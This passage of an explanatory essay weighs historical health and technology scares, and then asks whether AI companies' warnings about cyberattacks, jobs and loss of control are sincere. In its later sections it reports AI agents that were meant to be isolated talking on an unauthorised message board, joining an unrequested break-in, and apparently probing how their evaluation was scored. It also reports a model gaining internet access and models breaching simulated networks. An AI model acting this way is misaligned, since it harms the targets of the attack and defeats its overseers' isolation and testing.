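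Hansen and Tickner judged four of the 88 cases, about 5 per cent, to be plainly false alarms. Every case was on the list because somebody had already called it a scare. Twenty-eight of the entries cite *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a report from the industry-funded American Council on Science and Health. The 5 per cent therefore mainly reflects how often the accusers were right, by a strict standard, rather than how often warnings in general prove false. It also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Among the 32 alarms judged plainly real or plainly false, one in eight was false. If every undecided case and every unregulated alarm also proved mistaken, the total would be 47 out of 88, more than half.

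The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the criteria were biased towards finding danger, and that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled very uncertain risks "real". He gave examples in which they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Hansen and his colleagues also had a position to defend, since they concluded that false alarms were not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

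Cox's objection weakens some of the 28 "real" verdicts, but not those on ozone or second-hand smoke, where the evidence is much stronger. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their categories so that others could try.

A further problem is that they usually declined to call an alarm false when expert panels reached conflicting conclusions. A campaign could therefore keep its warning off the list of false alarms indefinitely by manufacturing enough doubt about a technology's safety to prolong the scientific dispute.

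The requirement that regulators acted also excludes some harmful alarms. In an article on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precaution, complained that the requirement leaves out scares that campaigners spread without any regulation. The group misread the list and put the MMR scare among the undecided cases, but MMR does illustrate its point. A 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, and large studies later found none. British vaccination rates fell, but the requirement excludes the case because no agency restricted the vaccine.

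Allan Mazur of Syracuse University found a much higher figure. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his 2004 book, he examined 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971, collected by an earlier researcher, and judged 18 warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) mistaken. The review calls a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries false, but Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided.

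Mazur looked for signs, visible from the start, that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaign groups, which supports the test of independent confirmation. Important exceptions include Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which she made as a writer and not as a research scientist. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be true as others.

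At the other extreme, Green (2011), in the unpublished manuscript *The Global Warming Alarm*, gathered 71 suggested parallels to warnings about climate change, kept 26, and judged that none had been accurate, aiming to predict that the climate warnings would fail too. One of the 26 was radon, which the statistician Andrew Gelman had worked on. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles to contextualize*, Gelman (2013) pointed out that Green had coded the radon forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saved lives. As he understood it, radon causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States, and Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk.

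All these counts start from alarms that became notorious. A count in drug safety avoids this by starting from a complete list. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 possible hazards that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported from its side-effects database between 2008 and 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 of them and acted on 78 per cent of those, usually by changing a label. Among the hazards reported in 2014 and 2015, the researchers found relevant published studies on 57 that the FDA had resolved. At least one study supported the FDA's action in 17 of these cases, or 30 per cent. The other 40 are not necessarily false alarms, because the FDA may have had unpublished evidence, and most of the published papers only described individual patients or small groups.

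Epidemiologists have had a similar argument. In 2008, several of them wrote that their field was especially prone to false alarms. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replied that they had offered few examples and had ignored the real dangers that the same kinds of error can hide. None of the counts can supply the starting probability that Bayes's rule requires, so a listener has to estimate it from what is known about the particular technology.

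### The campaigns nobody remembers

Historians know about hidden sponsors mainly through accidents and lawsuits. A desk burglary exposed Brown's letters, a trial revealed the railroads' methods, and open-records requests exposed the planning of Academics Review. No such records are available on any role European pesticide makers had in the resistance to GM crops. That may mean the companies did nothing, or only that nobody has obtained their correspondence.

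No one has counted the industry fear campaigns that failed. A campaign that frightened nobody would have left few newspaper stories, no court case and little reason for a historian to look. As an invented example, suppose companies secretly ran 40 campaigns and 10 succeeded. If historians found out about 8 of the successes and 1 of the 30 failures, they would conclude that about 90 per cent of such campaigns work, when the true figure is 25 per cent. Historians' real estimates would probably be too high for the same reason. This bias may also affect which failures we know about, since people remember the war of the currents partly because of the electric chair.

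Hindsight distorts the verdicts too. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the clear warning about CFCs to 1974. But by 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences had sharply cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss, and a careful historian writing then might have called the warning overstated. Hansen and Tickner make the same point about saccharin, since nobody in 1977 could have known that the result in rats would not apply to people. Some of today's verdicts will probably change.

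### What people could have known at the time

People could often apply the remedy test immediately. In 1888 anyone who knew the voltage of Edison's system could see that a 300-volt limit would cost him nothing. Californians could read the exemption for organic food in the text of Proposition 37 before they voted. It was also fairly easy to find out from newspapers and public hearings how old a concern was, and the critics' interests were usually obvious from their names.

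Independent confirmation was available only after someone had investigated. Solid evidence linking smoking to lung cancer did not appear until 1950, decades after the candy sellers' brochures.

Hidden payments and private papers took even longer to come to light. The Sun exposed Brown 14 months after his first letter to the press. The Atomic Energy Commission's suppressed accident figures came out after eight years, and the sugar industry's abandoned rat study after 47. It can take as long to find out whether an alarm would have spread without its sponsors, because economists need years of data from before and after. Makarin and colleagues published their estimates for Chernobyl 38 years after the explosion.

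An American who read the cigarette companies' *Frank Statement* in January 1954 could see from the signatures who had paid for it, and could have known that two careful studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That was enough to discount the companies' reassurance but not to prove bad faith, because the Reynolds chemist's review of the same research was still in the company's files.

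## What do these tests say about AI companies' warnings?

The warning that AI systems can carry out serious cyberattacks is well supported, because government testers and outside investigators have found much the same thing. Forecasts of mass unemployment and of people losing control of AI are far less certain, although both worries are older than the companies that now repeat them. The accusation that the companies invented the danger to sell products or shut out rivals does not fit the evidence well. But they have often warned the public about their technology while lobbying against binding rules for it.

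### Why would a company call its own product dangerous?

AI companies mostly warn about their own products, whereas Edison and the Long Island oil dealers warned about somebody else's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must "slow the pace" of improving AI so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a group of agents made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI had attacked another company's computers without being asked to.

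Some critics think warnings about AI's dangers help advertise it. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that talk of extinction is also a boast about the technology's power. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that such talk suggests only a few companies can build AI safely, which appeals to investors more than to consumers. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before.

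In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was too good at hacking. It gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws with the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Amodei repeated his warnings about jobs around the same time. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "fear-based marketing". Holding the model back cost Anthropic sales, but a launch with famous partners is also good publicity. Altman was criticising his closest competitor, and by September he too was warning that the most advanced models were dangerous.

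Other critics think the companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as calling the fear of extinction a weapon for lobbyists. The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI that year. He called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and said the bootleggers win, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

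Ng repeated the charge in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), citing as a precedent that oil companies had worked for years to make people afraid of nuclear energy. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the coal industry ran the best-documented American campaign against reactors, and that campaign was mostly about subsidies.

The charge also comes from the left. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, accuses corporations of orchestrating a panic to get regulations that protect the powerful. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

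Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all these commercial explanations clearly false in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Some people think the companies are not alarmed enough. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it of "gambling with our lives" and called for a development pause, which Amodei opposes.

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the people giving these warnings believe them, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to believe them.

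### Older than the companies

Concern about AI predates the commercial interest in it. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers had given it when they really wanted something else.

Some of today's executives held such views before they had anything to sell. Alexander links to a record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed the risk from superintelligence with campaigners. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate. Unlike organic food companies, which found a fear that other people had started, some AI companies were started by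 people who were already afraid.

This history is good evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence for any particular claim made in 2026, since a person who worried about superintelligence in 2013 can still misjudge what next year's models will do. The belief has also become useful for recruiting. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, so changing his mind would now make hiring harder.

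Readers can usually tell who is speaking, because the executives publish under their own names. They are less likely to know who funds some of the non-profit groups. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and the main funder of many organisations that study or warn about the risks of AI. This is public knowledge, but it means that those groups and Anthropic are not entirely independent sources.

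### What outsiders found

The attack that alarmed Amodei took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that hundreds had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

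METR's findings support Amodei's account of what happened, but they do not establish his forecast that a similar, more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He presents the forecast as his own worry, based on how fast the models are improving.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had never done so. The institute turned off the models' safeguards and put no defenders on the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A real company would be harder to attack, though a criminal could try more than once.

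Neither organisation sells AI models, but both exist to look for such dangers and would matter less if they never found any. They also depend on AI companies for access. Their findings are still much better evidence than an executive's essay, because they describe specific events and tests that OpenAI could dispute.

Alexander relies more on expert opinion. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This answers the claim that only companies are worried. But the researchers gave their opinions about the future and did not each investigate the danger, and they read many of the same papers, so Goldman's question about whether experts agree independently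 applies here.

Alexander also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, as an expert with no ties to a major AI company. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak about AI's dangers. His resignation makes his warnings more interesting, but he was not an outsider.

### Whom would the remedies bind?

Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work.

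In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that inviting in evaluators binds Anthropic very tightly. He points out that Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can report a problem, but cannot fine the company or halt its work. Publicity is a weaker sanction, though it may matter to a company that sells itself as careful.

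The second step would restrain Anthropic and its largest competitors more than smaller ones. If a speed limit covered only the most advanced models, companies further behind could catch up, which is the reverse of raising rivals' costs. The leaders could still benefit if everyone slowed down equally, because each could spend less without losing its place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei says coordination would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His proposal may be a good one, but it is therefore not a statement against interest.

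Rules on testing and audits are more likely to hurt small companies than large ones, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. The table shows how much a compliance cost of $20 million a year would matter to two hypothetical companies.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 40% |
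| Cost if the rule covers only models that take over $1 billion to train | $20 million | Nothing |

Ng's concern is reasonable for a rule that covers every developer, but much less reasonable for one with a high threshold. Anyone can check the threshold in a published bill without knowing its supporters' motives.

In August 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published an open letter warning of AI-driven cyberattacks on hospitals and water plants. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and give such places access to "capable defensive AI". The campaign group Public Citizen replied that if the threat was serious enough to need urgent government action, it also needed binding rules on the companies that created it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Helping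 hospitals defend themselves would reduce the danger, but it would also create customers for the signatories without requiring anything of them.

### Is it illegal to agree to slow down?

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei had published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs allege that this was an illegal agreement to compete less hard, which would make their subscriptions worth less. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

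The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Noerr doctrine protects such requests from antitrust liability, but it does not protect agreements among competitors, so Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

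To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, because competitors who separately announce similar opinions do not break antitrust law. Public praise for the same essay on the same day is some evidence of an agreement, but it is far from proof of a deal on who will slow down and by how much. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

The suit does not depend on AI being safe. The plaintiffs' own lawyer said AI could "kill us all" if companies control safety through private, self-serving agreements. The cigarette companies' 1960 agreement to stop advertising tar levels is a precedent for his worry.

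### What the companies asked for in private

The available research suggests that AI companies' lobbyists mostly asked officials for weak rules, whereas companies spreading fear to get regulation should have been asking for strict ones. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, leaving out anyone then affiliated with a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of rules to affect competition. One of them said that companies were not yet trying to create regulatory barriers for competitors, and another said that such barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost billions of dollars.

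Wei and colleagues also cite reports that companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private. But their study is small and early. The expert who saw no attempt to build barriers said this was because AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially, which is no longer true.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, such as lobbying or disputed readings of the law. The most common accompanying arguments were that "regulation stifles innovation", that rules are red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs, but their results show that when AI companies seek favourable treatment, journalists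 more often report them talking about lost innovation than about extinction.

These findings cover the whole industry, including companies such as Meta that have mostly played the dangers down. The two companies that warn most often, OpenAI and Anthropic, have behaved differently. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including weaker enforcement, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Birhane and colleagues also report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped form a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

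OpenAI's public requests for regulation are therefore hard to take at face value. Anthropic's record is more consistent, though it asked for weaker enforcement in 2024, which is a reason to read the details of whatever it now supports. Karpf's strongest point about Anthropic's conduct is that Amodei's worry led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay selling shares. Amodei could reply that a careful company needs money to stay in the lead and influence the others. But that argument would justify almost any profitable decision, so outsiders cannot use it to tell a sincere company from an insincere one.

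### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Employees who resign give up money, so their warnings are more credible than their employers'. Alexander says Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Alexander knows the field well, having co-written a widely read 2025 forecast of AI's dangers with Kokotajlo.

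Resignations are good evidence that people are sincere, but the number of resignations proves less about the danger than it seems to. Suppose 10,000 people have worked at the leading companies, and 1 in 500 would wrongly come to believe in a grave danger and resign over it. Twenty people would then have resigned even if the danger were imaginary, so what they saw at work matters more than how many of them left.

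In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The three dispute this, and one said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. If the researchers are right, other employees may be afraid to speak, and their silence would be poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

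OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet. A pause costs money, and a company that thought the problem was imaginary would have had little reason to order one. But the pause was short, and it became part of the company's publicity when a spokesperson cited it in answer to an Associated Press question about what OpenAI had to gain from its warnings.

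Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. American law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in such a filing, which should make its lawyers more careful than an essayist. However, investors usually sue over risks that a company left out, and seldom over risks it exaggerated, so its lawyers list every danger they can think of. Investors would learn more from a filing that called a danger minor than from another warning, because the company would be taking a risk by saying so.

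### Would people be worried anyway?

Coxon's resignation, which Anthropic did not want, set off much of the public discussion in September 2026. ABC News reports that the AI companies then saw his post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders. Fossil-fuel interests responded to Chernobyl in a similar way, except that the AI companies were talking about their own product.

Many of the public's fears also hurt the companies. Local opponents and others blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to figures quoted by Axios. In a poll cited by Axios in March 2026, only 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively. Several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI. In April OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies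 ‘need to do a much better job’*).

In his letter, Ng describes a British group's study of messages designed to raise alarm about AI. Warnings of extinction largely failed, while warnings about warfare, the environment, job losses and harm to children did better. If the companies warned of extinction to frighten the public, they chose one of the least effective messages, though it may still have impressed investors. It is not known how much the companies have added to public fear.

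Reassurances about AI deserve the same skepticism as the companies' warnings, because the people who play down the danger have interests at least as large. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and helped form the same political fund as Brockman. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, says he is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Jensen Huang, who complains that Americans trust AI too little, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

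### Cyberattacks, jobs and control

The AI companies' warning about cyberattacks is warranted, since independent investigators found that AI models are capable of such attacks and at least one real company suffered a break-in. It is also a strategic alarm, because the companies sell defensive AI. Officials have good reason to act on the warning, but also to get advice on what to buy from someone other than these companies.

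Amodei's warning about jobs is closer to advertising, because Anthropic sells its models to employers. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which employers might well take as a promise of lower wage bills. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Ng adds that some companies blame AI for layoffs when they had hired too many people during the pandemic. The warning is probably partly right about young workers, but the effect so far is much smaller than Amodei forecast.

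The warning about losing control is the hardest to judge. METR's findings show that AI agents can cooperate in ways their makers did not intend, which fits a worry people have had since Turing. No one has shown that the problem will grow into a catastrophe, but officials do not need certainty to act. Amodei suggests that a rogue group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion and a $30 billion slowdown would prevent all of it, the slowdown would be worthwhile once the chance of the disaster passed 10 per cent. The threshold would be higher if slowing AI delayed new medicines, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. It would be much lower if the disaster were extinction.

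It is too early to apply two of the most useful tests. Historians have no archive of AI companies' papers like the one that tobacco lawsuits produced, though the subscribers' suit could bring some messages between executives to light if it gets far enough. There is also too little record of past predictions. Amodei has at least dated his forecasts, which run until 2030 for jobs and September 2027 for the internet. The internet forecast will be difficult to score because he said only that agents could be capable of the attack, so he may be right even if none happens. Testers could check it by measuring what the models of 2027 can do on a simulated network.
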